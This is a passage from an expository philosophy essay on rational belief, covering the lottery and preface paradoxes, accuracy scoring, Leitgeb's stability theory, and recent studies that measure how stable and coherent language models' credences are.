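A diagram shows why this works. The horizontal axis is the credence in heads, and the vertical axis is the credence in tails. Perfect accuracy is the point (1, 0) if the coin lands heads and (0, 1) if it lands tails, and the coherent credences form the straight line between these points. Moving from any point off the line to the nearest point on it reduces the distance to every point on the line, including both ends. For example, the nearest point to (0.7, 0.6) is (0.55, 0.45).

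Conversely, no set of credences dominates a coherent one on the Brier score. Someone with coherent credences expects them to score better than any particular alternative, so she can't regard another set as sure to do at least as well.

These results depend on how one measures distance from the truth. Suppose one of three horses will win a race, and someone has credence 1/3 in each horse winning. If we add up the differences without squaring them, her total is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. If she had credence 0 in each horse winning, which is incoherent, her total would be only 1, whichever horse won. Joyce's conditions exclude this measure, but Patrick Maher objected in 2002 that Joyce's reasons support only a weaker condition, which is not enough to prove the theorem.

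Easwaran and Fitelson raised another objection, based on evidence. Suppose the person with credences of 0.7 and 0.6 knows only that the chance of heads is 0.7. Every pair of credences that dominates hers has a credence in heads other than 0.7, so moving to any of them would go against her evidence. But her evidence also implies that the chance of tails is 0.3, which counts against her credence of 0.6 in tails. She can become coherent by lowering that credence alone to 0.3. The new pair would not dominate her old one, because it would score worse if the coin landed tails.

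### Why accuracy supports coherence but not consistency

Joyce's argument works because credences can change by small amounts. The person with credences of 0.7 and 0.6 can lower both slightly and be better off whether the coin lands heads or tails. Clara can't adjust her outright beliefs this way, since she either believes that a ticket will lose or doesn't. If she drops one of these beliefs, she avoids losing 9 points if that ticket wins, but gives up 1 point if any of the other 99 wins.

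The two standards also differ in that a consistent set of beliefs could be entirely true, whereas coherent credences usually cannot be perfectly accurate. If Clara has credence 0.99 that each of the 100 tickets will lose, her credences have a Brier score of 0.99 whichever ticket wins, while a perfect score is 0. Nobody thinks she should therefore become certain that a particular ticket will win. Requiring that perfect accuracy be possible would rule out every credence except 0 and 1.

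This helps to answer the objection that someone with inconsistent beliefs is certain to be wrong about something. Foley replied that she may have no better set to replace them, and Clara's scores support this. If she stops believing that ticket 100 will lose, she gains a 1 percent chance that all her beliefs are true, but her expected score falls by 0.9 points. This would be worthwhile only if having no false beliefs earned a bonus of more than 90 points, almost as much as all her other beliefs combined. Someone who valued perfection that highly could still defend consistency, but would need a reason beyond the value of each true belief.

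### Where the weights come from

Another objection is that the relative weights of truth and error are arbitrary. Dorst argues that W must be greater than R because otherwise believing both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails would be at least as good as believing neither. Florian Steinberger and Mattias Skipper reply that the scores are supposed to explain why it is irrational to believe a contradictory pair, but Dorst relies on that irrationality to choose the scores.

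Siscoe's *Accuracy Across Doxastic Attitudes* describes a way around this that Matthew Hewson proposed in 2020. Hewson holds that a set of beliefs is permissible only if it is as accurate as possible in every case that it leaves open. A contradictory pair leaves no case open, so he can rule it out without assuming anything about the weights. But his view also rules out every other inconsistent set, including Clara's beliefs and those of an author who admits to an error. It also requires closure, so anyone who adopts it has to solve the paradoxes some other way.

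Easwaran argues instead that an attitude with R greater than W is not really belief. Suppose a person gained 3 points for holding some attitude to a truth and lost 1 point for holding it to a falsehood. She would do best to hold it to any proposition in which her credence is above 0.25, so if her credence in rain were 0.4, she would hold it both to rain and to no rain. This looks more like treating something as a live possibility than believing it. She would stop treating "no rain" as a live possibility only if her credence in rain were above 0.75, which is much closer to what we mean by believing that it will rain. If we call that state belief, the weights swap, so that a true belief gains 1 point and a false one loses 3.

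In his reply, Easwaran explains why W should not be smaller than R, but not how much larger it should be. Two people with the same evidence and a credence of 0.65 in a proposition can therefore differ in what they should believe. Someone with R = 2 and W = 3 has a threshold of 0.6 and should believe the proposition, while someone with R = 1 and W = 2 has a threshold of about 0.67 and should suspend judgement. James attributed such differences to people's temperaments. Those who think that a body of evidence allows only one rational set of beliefs will find such differences hard to accept.

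The case against consistency does not depend on the exact weights, however. Even if the penalty for a false belief is 999 times the reward for a true one, believing that every ticket will lose scores better than suspending judgement in a lottery with 1,001 tickets. Only an infinite penalty would rule out inconsistent beliefs in every lottery, however large, and it would also mean that nothing with a credence below 1 was ever worth believing.

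Dorst adds that the weights, and therefore the threshold, can change with the question. Suppose Steve has 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 520 other people have one each. A natural answer to "Who will win?" is "I think Steve will", even though he will probably lose. A natural answer to "Will Steve win or lose?" is "I think he'll lose." Dorst suggests that the first question reduces the penalty for being wrong about who will win. If a true answer earns 1 point and the penalty falls from 2 points to just over 0.92, the threshold for believing that Steve will win falls from about 0.67 to 0.48.

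Without some limit, changing the weights like this could allow someone to believe both that Steve will win and that he will lose. Dorst prevents this by linking the weights for a proposition to those for its negation, so that if one threshold is below 0.5, the two must add up to more than 1. If the threshold for Steve's winning is 0.48, the threshold for his losing must be above 0.52, so nobody should believe both. The theory could still fit almost any pattern of beliefs if the weights could change freely from one question to another, so Dorst has to show that the weights depend on what people are trying to find out.

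### Adding up the scores of separate beliefs

The calculations so far score each belief separately. But people also care about how their beliefs fit together. A detective with five true beliefs that explain a murder may be in a better position than one with five unrelated true beliefs about the victim's furniture, even though both get the same score if every true belief counts equally.

Weighting some truths more heavily than others would help with this example, but it would still treat the value of each belief as independent of the rest. Dorst argues that the Lockean thesis survives even without assuming independence. Suppose someone forms her beliefs one at a time, and the value of a new belief can depend on what she already believes, but adding a true belief always raises her score and adding a false one always lowers it. When she comes to the last proposition, she should believe it if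 her credence is above the threshold at which the expected gain equals the expected loss.

Dorst then claims that the order in which someone considers questions should not affect what it is rational for her to believe. Otherwise, she could make a belief rational just by choosing a convenient order. Since any proposition could have come last, each must have a threshold. In Dorst's proof, this threshold can vary between propositions, but it can't depend on the person's other beliefs.

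A defender of consistency could argue that adding a true belief can make a set worse if it makes the set inconsistent. In Clara's lottery, a penalty of more than 0.9 points for inconsistency would give the set without a belief about ticket 100 the higher expected score. But a defender who adds this penalty is assuming that inconsistency is bad in itself, which is what they were supposed to show. A small fixed penalty also wouldn't justify the cautious view that Clara should believe only that some ticket will win, since that belief alone scores 90 points less than the inconsistent set.

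The way people use beliefs may give a better reason to care about fit. Julia Staffel argues that outright beliefs simplify reasoning by letting people ignore small chances of error, and that this can justify some loss of accuracy. Clara's beliefs are less useful for simplifying reasoning than most, because she can't safely rely on all of them at once. She therefore has a practical reason to prefer a consistent set when drawing conclusions from many beliefs together, but less reason when answering separate questions about individual tickets.

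### True beliefs that seem irrational to hold

Littlejohn, in *Who Cares What You Accurately Believe?*, doubts that accuracy is what makes beliefs rational. He defends inconsistent beliefs elsewhere, but he thinks the argument from accuracy also permits beliefs that are plainly irrational. Suppose a lottery draw has taken place but Clara hasn't seen the result. Many philosophers think she can't know from the odds alone that her ticket lost. If they are right, "my ticket lost, but I don't know that it did" is almost as likely to be true as "my ticket lost". Believing it would raise her expected accuracy score. Yet it seems absurd to believe something and also believe you don't know it.

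Littlejohn also describes a man who enters a machine that simulates experiences and forgets that he is inside it. The man seems to see the Chicago Cubs win a place in the World Series and, by coincidence, they have just done so in the real world. His belief is true, but he has lost touch with the world, and Littlejohn sees little value in the belief.

Julien Dutant and Fitelson respond to problems of this kind by scoring beliefs for knowledge instead of truth. On their proposal, as Siscoe explains, a belief earns R points if the person is in a position to know that it is true and loses W points if she is not. Her credence that she is in a position to know the proposition then has to reach the threshold. If she can't know that her ticket lost, she should not believe it, however likely it is. Someone who has written a carefully researched book may still believe each of her claims, because she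 is probably in a position to know each one.

Siscoe says that such an author should also believe that her book contains an error. But if her only evidence is a record of past mistakes, it is statistical, like Clara's evidence about her ticket. Anyone who thinks that Clara can't know that her ticket lost needs to explain why the author can know that there is an error. This difficulty does not arise when the evidence of error is testimony. In Littlejohn's example, someone memorises a phone book and then finds a torn correction slip that reports an error but no longer shows where it is. The slip seems able to give her knowledge that there is an error, just as the phone book can give her knowledge of most of its entries. So even when knowledge is what counts, she may do best to believe every entry and also believe that one is wrong.

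Dorst defends scoring for truth by agreeing with Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre that belief is weak. People often form opinions from statistics alone, as when they tell a friend that she will probably like a fruit because most people do. For Dorst, what a person is sure of must be consistent and closed under deduction, and being sure requires a credence of 1. Clara can think that each ticket will lose without being sure of it. She can be sure that one ticket will win and combine that with anything else she is sure of without reaching a contradiction.

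## The stability theory of belief and a test of it in language models

Dorst requires closure only for what a person is certain of. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb has tried to extend closure to uncertain beliefs without giving up the Lockean thesis. On his stability theory, a rational person believes whatever reaches a threshold of credence, and her beliefs are also consistent and closed under conjunction. These requirements can all be met because the threshold varies with her credences and with the possibilities she distinguishes.

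### Beliefs that stay probable

Leitgeb (2014), in *Lecture 3*, asks what it takes for a perfectly rational agent's beliefs and degrees of belief to cohere. His answer, the Humean thesis, is that her beliefs must be stable. A belief is stable if its probability stays high, say above 1/2, when she supposes anything she does not disbelieve, whether she believes it or suspends judgement on it.

Suppose Maria has lost her keys. Her credence is 0.6 that they are in the kitchen, 0.3 that they are in the car and 0.1 that they are at the office. If the strongest thing she believes is that they are in the kitchen or the car, she rules out only the office. Her belief is compatible with the keys not being in the kitchen. On that supposition, the probability that they are in the kitchen or the car is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, so she would keep her belief.

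With finitely many possibilities, it is enough to check the supposition that lowers the probability of Maria's strongest belief the most. This is the supposition that the truth is either the least probable possibility the belief leaves open or one of those it excludes. If the first has probability w and the excluded ones have a combined probability of e, the belief's probability on that supposition is w/(w + e), which is above 1/2 exactly when w is greater than e. So each possibility left open must be more probable than all the excluded ones together, which is the condition that Flaminio and colleagues found for Lockean beliefs to be closed under deduction.

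| Maria's strongest belief about the keys | Least probable possibility left open | Excluded possibilities combined | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| In the kitchen or the car | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes |
| In the kitchen or at the office | 0.1 | 0.3 | No |
| In the car or at the office | 0.1 | 0.6 | No |
| In one of the three places | 0.1 | 0 | Yes |

Maria may therefore choose among three strongest beliefs, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 1. Leitgeb showed that choosing one amounts to choosing a Lockean threshold equal to its probability, as Mierzewski (2025) explains in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*. If her strongest belief is that the keys are in the kitchen or the car, her threshold is 0.9. This threshold is different from the level of 1/2, which the probabilities of her beliefs have to stay above when she supposes other things.

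She could not have a threshold of 0.7, because she would then believe "kitchen or car" (0.9) and "kitchen or office" (0.7) but not their conjunction, "kitchen" (0.6). So on Leitgeb's theory, a person can't choose a threshold in advance and apply it to whatever credences she comes to have.

Leitgeb also proposed a stricter version, the stability rule, under which a person should adopt the strongest stable belief. Maria should then believe that her keys are in the kitchen, even though her credence in this is only 0.6. If she wanted her credence in her beliefs to stay above 0.7 on every supposition, each possibility they left open would have to be more than 7/3 times as probable as all the excluded ones together. Her strongest stable belief would then be that the keys are in the kitchen or the car.

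### Why stable beliefs can be combined

Closure follows from stability by a short argument. Suppose someone has stable beliefs in p and in q but doesn't believe "p and q". Then she doesn't disbelieve "at least one of p and q is false", since disbelieving that would mean believing "p and q". Both p and q must therefore have a probability above 1/2 on the supposition that at least one of them is false. But on that supposition they can't both be true, so their probabilities can sum to at most 1. Two numbers above 1/2 sum to more than 1, so she must believe "p and q" after all. (If the supposition has probability 0, she is already certain of the conjunction.)

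She can repeat the argument until she has combined all her beliefs. Leitgeb also rules out believing a contradiction, so her beliefs must be consistent as a whole. The proof works only if the threshold that a belief's probability must stay above is at least 1/2. With a threshold of 0.4, p and q could each have a probability of 0.45 given that at least one of them is false.

### How Clara divides the possibilities

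If Clara treats each of her 1,000 tickets winning as a separate possibility, she can't rule any out, because all are equally probable. Her strongest stable belief is then that some ticket will win, which she already knew from the rules.

But suppose she distinguishes only two possibilities, that ticket 1 wins and that another ticket wins. The second has a probability of 0.999, so she may believe that ticket 1 will lose. Her evidence is the same whichever way she divides the possibilities, and so is her credence of 0.999 that ticket 1 will lose.

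Many philosophers object that a rational belief should not depend on how someone divides the possibilities. According to Staffel, Leitgeb emphasised this dependence in 2014 but not in his earlier paper. Leitgeb replies that the division comes from the question the person is considering. If Clara wonders whether her own ticket will win, two possibilities are enough. If she wonders which ticket will win, she needs all 1,000, and then she has no reason to rule out one rather than another. Leitgeb requires her beliefs to be consistent within each context, but she can't combine her beliefs from 1,000 separate questions.

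This reasonably describes how people think about lotteries, but the same thing happens to beliefs that don't rest on lottery odds, such as Bob's belief, based on the broadcast, that he lost the community lottery. If he asks only whether he won, he may believe that he lost. But if he also distinguishes the two million numbers that Doerpmund's unrelated computer might have picked, each combination of his losing and a particular number being picked is only about half as probable as his having won, and his belief is no longer stable.

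Leitgeb could answer that nobody would sensibly ask about the lottery and the computer's number together. But people do ask questions with several parts, and the theory would then need to explain which details belong in the same question, because its formula takes the division as given.

Reasoning by cases runs into a similar problem. Mierzewski shows that beliefs formed by the stability rule violate even weak principles of this kind. Suppose a friend is coming by train or by bus, and your credences are 0.3 that he comes by train and is on time, 0.2 that he comes by train and is late, and the same for the bus. If you learn which he took, you should believe that he will be on time, because the probability of that is 0.6 and the probability that he will be late is 0.4. If you don't know which he took, believing that he will be on time leaves open two possibilities of 0.3 each, and each is less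 probable than the two excluded possibilities together, which add up to 0.4. The rule therefore doesn't allow you to believe it yet, even though you would believe it whichever answer you got and your credence in it would be 0.6 throughout.

The theory also gives no weight to the kind of evidence behind a credence. When Bob asks only whether he won the national lottery, he may believe on the basis of the odds that he lost, just as he may for the community lottery. Anyone persuaded by Nelkin or Smith would have to add a condition to the theory.

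### What the author of a long book may believe

The theory is more restrictive for the author of a book of 59 independent claims, each with credence 0.95. If she distinguishes every combination of true and false claims, her strongest stable belief is that they are not all false. She can exclude the case in which every claim is false, because each case with exactly one true claim is 19 times as probable. But she can't also exclude the 59 equally probable cases with exactly one true claim, because together they are more probable than any single case with exactly two. The same problem arises at each higher number of true claims. The theory therefore does not allow her to believe any particular claim in her book, or to believe that the book contains an error.

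She does better if she asks only how many of the claims are false. Six errors have a probability of about 0.046, and seven or more have a combined probability of 0.027, so she may believe that at most six are false. The theory still does not allow her to believe that there is at least one error, even though her credence in it is 0.95. An error-free book has a probability of 0.048, slightly more than a book with six errors. If she ruled out an error-free book, she would also have to rule out six errors, then five, and so on until no possibility was left.

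Leitgeb's response to the preface paradox fits this second division. He thinks that someone who publishes a great many statements asserts and believes only that the vast majority of them are true. In conversation, a speaker who makes a single remark does assert what she says. Cevolani, who discusses Leitgeb's solution, instead develops a notion of fallible belief that entitles the author to believe the contents of the book.

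Leitgeb's proposal describes many authors well, but readers also ask about particular claims. A historian asked whether a treaty dates from 1648 will usually say yes without qualification, and the theory lets her believe it when that is the only question. If she then considers whether her book contains any errors, she may believe that it does. She avoids inconsistency only because these are separate contexts, as on Clarke's view. The assistant with 500 answers gives them together with the remark that some are wrong. If it considers how many are wrong, the theory permits it to believe that at most 11 are, but not that at least one is, despite a credence of 0.993. This seems backwards, since the remark is among the safest things the assistant could say.

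### Reading beliefs and suppositions from 12 models

Researchers can measure stability whether or not it is a good norm for belief. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) adapted the Humean thesis to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models were from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. They were released between February 2024 and March 2025, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current models.

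The statements covered the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Some were true (Surat is in India) and some were false (Palembang is in the Dominican Republic). Others used invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", so that a model would have no fact to recall.

Dies and colleagues trained a probe to classify statements as true, false or neither from a model's activations. They counted a statement as a belief if "true" was its most probable class, as a disbelief if "false" was, and as suspended judgement if "neither" was. Each model had between 606 and 715 beliefs in each domain. Because the probe learned from statements labelled with the correct answers, its output shows how well those labels can be recovered from the activations, which may not be the same as what the model takes to be true. They describe the probe's probabilities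 as estimates of support rather than direct observations of the model's credences.

For each model and domain, they set the threshold at the lowest probability of "true" that the probe gave to any statement it had classed as a belief, rather than choosing one in advance. With three classes, "true" can be the most probable at just over 1/3, and the thresholds ranged from 0.357 to 0.557. All 12 thresholds for word definitions were below 1/2. The proof that stable beliefs can be combined fails below 1/2, so a model could have inconsistent beliefs even if all of them were perfectly stable in this sense.

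To measure how supposing x affects a belief P, the researchers gave the model the sentence "Given x, P" and read its activations with another probe, trained on sentences of this form. They did this for each belief, supposing in turn every other statement in the domain that the model did not disbelieve. The graded stability of P is the share of these suppositions under which P's probability stays above the threshold. A belief that stays above it under 900 of 1,000 suppositions scores 0.9, but Leitgeb's theory would count it as unstable.

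| Domain | Typical graded stability | Typical distance from coherence | Extra wavering by less stable beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.88 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Medical uses | 0.71 | 0.052 | 0.026 |
| Word definitions | 0.74 | 0.062 | 0.022 |

The table gives medians across the 12 models. Beliefs about cities had the highest median stability in every model except the smallest Llama. The size of the gap between domains depends partly on the method. When the researchers gave the models "x and P" and calculated the conditional probability from that, scores in all three domains moved close to 1 and the gap shrank. The two methods still ranked the beliefs within each model similarly, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the scores.

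A belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability in a typical model, so stability was not just another measure of confidence. The same beliefs also tended to be unusually stable or fragile for their probability across different models. This could reflect how the models connect their beliefs, but Dies and colleagues acknowledge that it could also come from the statements themselves or from using the same kind of probe on every model. Most pairs of statements in the study are largely unrelated. Supposing that one city is in India should hardly affect a belief about where another city is, so a drop in probability may reflect the wording "Given x, P" more than any conflict between beliefs.

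### Why high stability scores can hide an inconsistency

The study tested each belief against one other statement at a time, which would miss the inconsistency in the lottery paradox. Suppose Clara believes of each of her 1,000 tickets that it will lose, and also believes that one will win. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 998/999 given that ticket 2 will lose, and 0.999 given that one ticket will win. With a threshold of 0.99, all 1,001 of her beliefs would have a perfect graded stability of 1 when tested against one another, although they can't all be true.

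Leitgeb's theory excludes these beliefs because it considers every supposition that Clara doesn't disbelieve, including "ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win". On that supposition, the probability that ticket 1 will lose is only 1/2. The study supposed only individual statements from its lists, not either-or combinations like this one. Its scores therefore show how well each of a model's beliefs holds up when the others are supposed one at a time, but not whether a large set of them is consistent.

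The test of coherence was also limited to pairs. Dies and colleagues asked whether the probabilities for P, for x and for "Given x, P" could all come from a single distribution over true, false and neither. In the three-valued logic they used, "Given x, P" can be true only if P is true, so its probability of being true can't exceed P's. At most 0.21% of pairs met all four conditions of this kind in any model and domain.

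That figure sounds worse than it is, because the probabilities came from separately trained probes and even a tiny discrepancy counts as a failure. For example, if the probe gives a belief almost no chance of being false, giving "Given x, P" a slightly higher probability than that breaks one of the conditions. The researchers also measured how far the nine probabilities for each pair would have to move to become coherent. The typical distances were between 0.015 and 0.062, or roughly 1.5 to 6 percentage points for each probability. A shift of that size could still move a belief across the threshold and change its stability score. Even if every pair had been exactly coherent, the probabilities for all the statements together might not have been.

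### Less stable beliefs and wavering under challenge

The researchers also tested whether stability predicts how a model responds when a user questions its answer. They paired beliefs that had nearly equal probabilities but different stability scores. The model judged whether each statement was true or false, then received three challenges, such as "Are you sure about that?" After each challenge, the researchers measured how much the probability of the model's original answer had changed, in either direction.

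Across 12 models and three domains, the less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 comparisons. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 comparisons and entirely below zero in one, and it included zero in the other 24. The typical difference was also small, between about 1 and 3 percentage points per round. The results suggest a weak tendency for less stable beliefs to waver more, though the data are inconclusive for most individual models.

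The challenges gave the model no new information about the statement, so they tested its response to social pressure rather than to evidence. A model that kept its answer under this pressure might have been right to do so, or it might have kept its answer even when given a good argument against it. Dies and colleagues warn against training models to maximise stability, because a false belief that survived all counterevidence would be highly stable.

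## Credences in language models and how coherent they are

Dies and colleagues tested the coherence of probabilities that probes extract from a model's activations. Other researchers have used a model's yes and no answers or the probabilities it states. Their 2026 tests found some incoherence in almost every model, though only a little in the best ones.

### A credence from yes and no answers

Hofweber and colleagues start from the question "Is it the case that p?" The simplest proposal would be that a model's credence in p is the probability that its next token is "yes". This would usually be too low, because the model might agree in other words, such as "indeed", or avoid the question by replying that an AI model can't address such matters. Hofweber and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the replies that agree, as(p), and of all the replies that disagree, ds(p), and ignore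 the rest:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

They think counting only "yes" and "no" may be accurate enough in practice. They leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that p" because these also include a description of the model's confidence, which may not match its credence.

Suppose someone asks a model whether a bridge opened before 1900. The model agrees with probability 0.72, disagrees with probability 0.08 and avoids the question with probability 0.20. Its credence is 0.72/0.80, or 0.90. In a new conversation, the person asks whether it is true that the bridge did not open before 1900. The model now agrees with probability 0.248 and disagrees with probability 0.552, which gives a credence of 0.31.

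The two credences sum to 1.21, so they are incoherent. The definition deliberately allows this, because Hofweber and colleagues regard the match between agreeing with not-p and disagreeing with p as a norm for rational believers, not as part of what a credence is. A definition that forced the two credences to sum to 1 would hide the model's mistake.

A bookmaker can turn the excess into a Dutch book, as with the incoherent credences in rain. The model will pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bridge opened before 1900, and 31 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it didn't. Only one ticket can win, so the model is sure to lose 21 cents. If the credences had summed to less than 1, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from the model instead.

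### Whether these numbers measure credences

Hofweber and colleagues limit their definition to "revealed" belief, meaning what a model's answers express. This definition would give the wrong result for a model that lies. A probe might detect the lie, if probes track belief at all. A stated probability is also only text, which the model may have learned to write by imitating people.

The definition can also misstate a model's credence if training rewarded the model for correct answers. Suppose a coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads, and someone asks the model whether it will land heads. The model's best policy is to say "yes" every time. The definition would then assign it a credence close to 1, even if the model internally represents the chance correctly as 0.6. If someone asked whether each of three equally good horses will win a race, the same policy would produce "no" for each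 horse, and the definition would assign three credences close to 0.

Keeling and Street doubt that any of the usual methods reliably measures credences, even if models have them. A single stated probability is one random draw from the many a model might have given. Asking repeatedly reduces this problem, but the results still depend on the temperature setting. In the bridge example, if we count only "yes" and "no", lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would change the credences from 0.90 and 0.31 to about 0.99 and 0.17. The sure loss would fall from 21 cents to about 16. At a temperature close to 0, the credences would be almost exactly 1 and 0, and the incoherence would disappear.

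Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all possible tokens. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why a model's credences should show up in the distribution of its answers. They raise a similar doubt about probes, because a probe that predicts which sentences are true might be detecting a desire if the model's desires happened to correlate with the truth.

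In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein objects that neither token probabilities nor the internal states that probes measure play the role of beliefs. A person's beliefs combine with her desires to produce actions, whereas a model's token probabilities produce its output directly. A model could in principle have beliefs and desires that together determine its token probabilities, but Goldstein thinks its outputs would still lack the coherence of rational action.

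If these doubts are right, a failed test of coherence may show only that the numbers are poor measures of what the model believes. But the failure still matters to people who rely on the numbers because, whether or not the model has beliefs, someone who asks about the bridge will get a different impression depending on how she words the question.

### Guaranteed profits on stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence by the profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against a model's stated probabilities. They showed 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about its return on the next trading day. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and wrote a statement for each set of ranges, that the return would fall in one of the ranges in that set. Leaving out the impossible statement and the certain one gave 14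 statements. They had the models judge each statement in a separate session, and repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

A program then found the set of bets with the highest guaranteed profit per dollar of stake, where the stake is what a ticket pays if it wins. The two tickets in the bridge example have a total stake of $2, so the profit is 10.5 cents per dollar. The highest guaranteed profit per dollar also measures how far the probabilities are from coherence, because it equals the smallest limit on the change to each probability that still allows the whole set to be made coherent. In the bridge example, the nearest coherent credences are 0.795 and 0.205, each 0.105 from the original.

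In one of the less coherent cases, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return falling in one range, 0.3833 to the next range, and 0.8167 to either, though the first two sum to only 0.7833. A bookmaker could buy tickets on the two separate ranges from the model, sell it a ticket on the combined range, and profit by about 1.1 cents per dollar whatever the stock did.

The average profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150 percent would be perfectly coherent.

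A closer examination of GPT-OSS-120B showed that its incoherence was mostly not random. When the model was asked every question five times, 95 percent of its answers were identical in all five rounds, and averaging the rounds reduced the guaranteed profit only modestly. Irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect. Mentioning that the user had drunk coffee that morning, or that her phone battery was at 70 percent, made the forecasts significantly less coherent.

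In one of the most harmful remarks, the user claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent. It accompanied every statement, including pairs that could not both be true. A model that moved towards 70 percent each time would give both statements in such a pair too much probability.

Useful information had mixed effects on coherence. Adding the number of past returns in each range made the forecasts more coherent, but telling the model to count them itself and then apply its judgement made them much less coherent. Adding a news headline about the company also made them less coherent. The forecasts were often incoherent when the model considered the statements separately, but when the researchers asked for all 14 probabilities in one request, the guaranteed profit fell to roughly what rounding alone would produce.

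### Exclusive answers that sum to more or less than one

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested two models on 160 questions, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In one set, a sentence might follow from another, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not. One model, Jev, returns probabilities instead of text. The other, Qwen3.8-27B, is an ordinary language model, which they ran without letting it reason first. They measured Qwen's credences both from its first-token probabilities of "yes" and "no", which is close to the method of Hofweber and colleagues, and by asking it to state a probability.

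| | Jev | Qwen, token probabilities | Qwen, stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of p and not-p from summing to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum for p and not-p | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Average sum for the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| "Yes" to both p and not-p, out of 480 pairs | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both p and not-p, out of 480 pairs | 1 | 196 | 10 |

A bookmaker could sell Jev a ticket on each of the three labels, each paying $1 if its label is correct, and make 14 cents on average. If Qwen priced the tickets by its token probabilities, the bookmaker could buy all three for 71 cents and make 29 cents. Qwen's stated probabilities usually add up to more than 1, so its incoherence depends partly on how one measures its credences.

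A policy of giving the best yes-or-no answer could explain why Qwen's token probabilities for three labels sum to less than 1, as with the three horses. But it can't explain the 196 pairs in which "no" was the more likely answer to both a statement and its negation, because if a label probably doesn't apply, the best answer to the negation is "yes". On average, Qwen gave a probability of only 0.11 to the statement that one sentence followed from the other, and only 0.42 to the statement that it did not.

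Multiple-choice tests can show a much larger excess. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open-weight models for their confidence in each of a question's four options separately. They did not report the sums, but their results imply a minimum. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, stated confidence differed from the actual rate of correct answers by about 68 percentage points on average. That difference cannot exceed the average confidence plus the share of options that are correct, which is 25 percent. The average confidence was therefore at least 43 percent, and the four confidences summed to at least 1.7 on average, when they should sum to 1.

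The models also gave the same answer more confidence when it appeared as their own reply than when a user had supplied it. When they stated their confidence as a percentage, the average increase was 18 percentage points. The researchers had inserted all four options in turn, including the wrong ones, so the models had not worked out the answers themselves, which is a reason a person may reasonably have for trusting an answer more.

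### Failures that remain after rewording

A model whose answers change with the wording will look incoherent even if its errors cancel out over many wordings. Li and colleagues found that Jev's incoherence was about five times what random variation between identical requests would produce, but they did not test different wordings of the same question. Jev's probability for the same event differed by about 0.06 depending on whether the event was described as "not X" or "either Y or Z". Its probabilities for p and not-p missed summing to 1 by roughly the same amount on average, so some of that error may come from sensitivity to wording.

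Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated the two effects using the law of total probability. If Z is either true or false, coherence requires that:

P(X) = P(Z) × P(X given Z) + P(not Z) × P(X given not Z)

In one test item, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Given everyone's track record, the probability that one of the sources is careful is 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if that source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The probability that it will close, P(X), is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or about 0.307. Potash asked seven models for each of these probabilities in a separate call and compared each model's direct answer for P(X) with the value its other answers implied.

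Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. If the direct answer is too high in some wordings and too low in others, the errors may cancel out, but rewording won't help if the answer is too high by a similar amount every time. He measured the differences in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near a probability of 0.5, a difference of 0.1 on this scale is about 2.5 percentage points.

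| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings (95% interval) | Variation from rewording | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
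| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap can be larger than the average gap because its formula gives more weight to large errors and it covers fewer questions. DeepSeek's answers, for example, were almost exactly coherent on most questions but far from coherent on a few.

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's gap comes mostly from changes in how the question is worded, so averaging its answers over several wordings should reduce it. Much of Gemini's gap persists across wordings, so averaging would not remove that part. A fixed correction would not help much either, because the direct answer was too high on some questions and too low on others.

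All seven models were nearly coherent on simple problems that stated every number. Most did worse when the evidence used words such as "usually", and especially when the proposition required several linked claims to be true. On the hardest group of questions, Haiku's average gap was 0.80, about the difference between probabilities of 50 and 69 percent.

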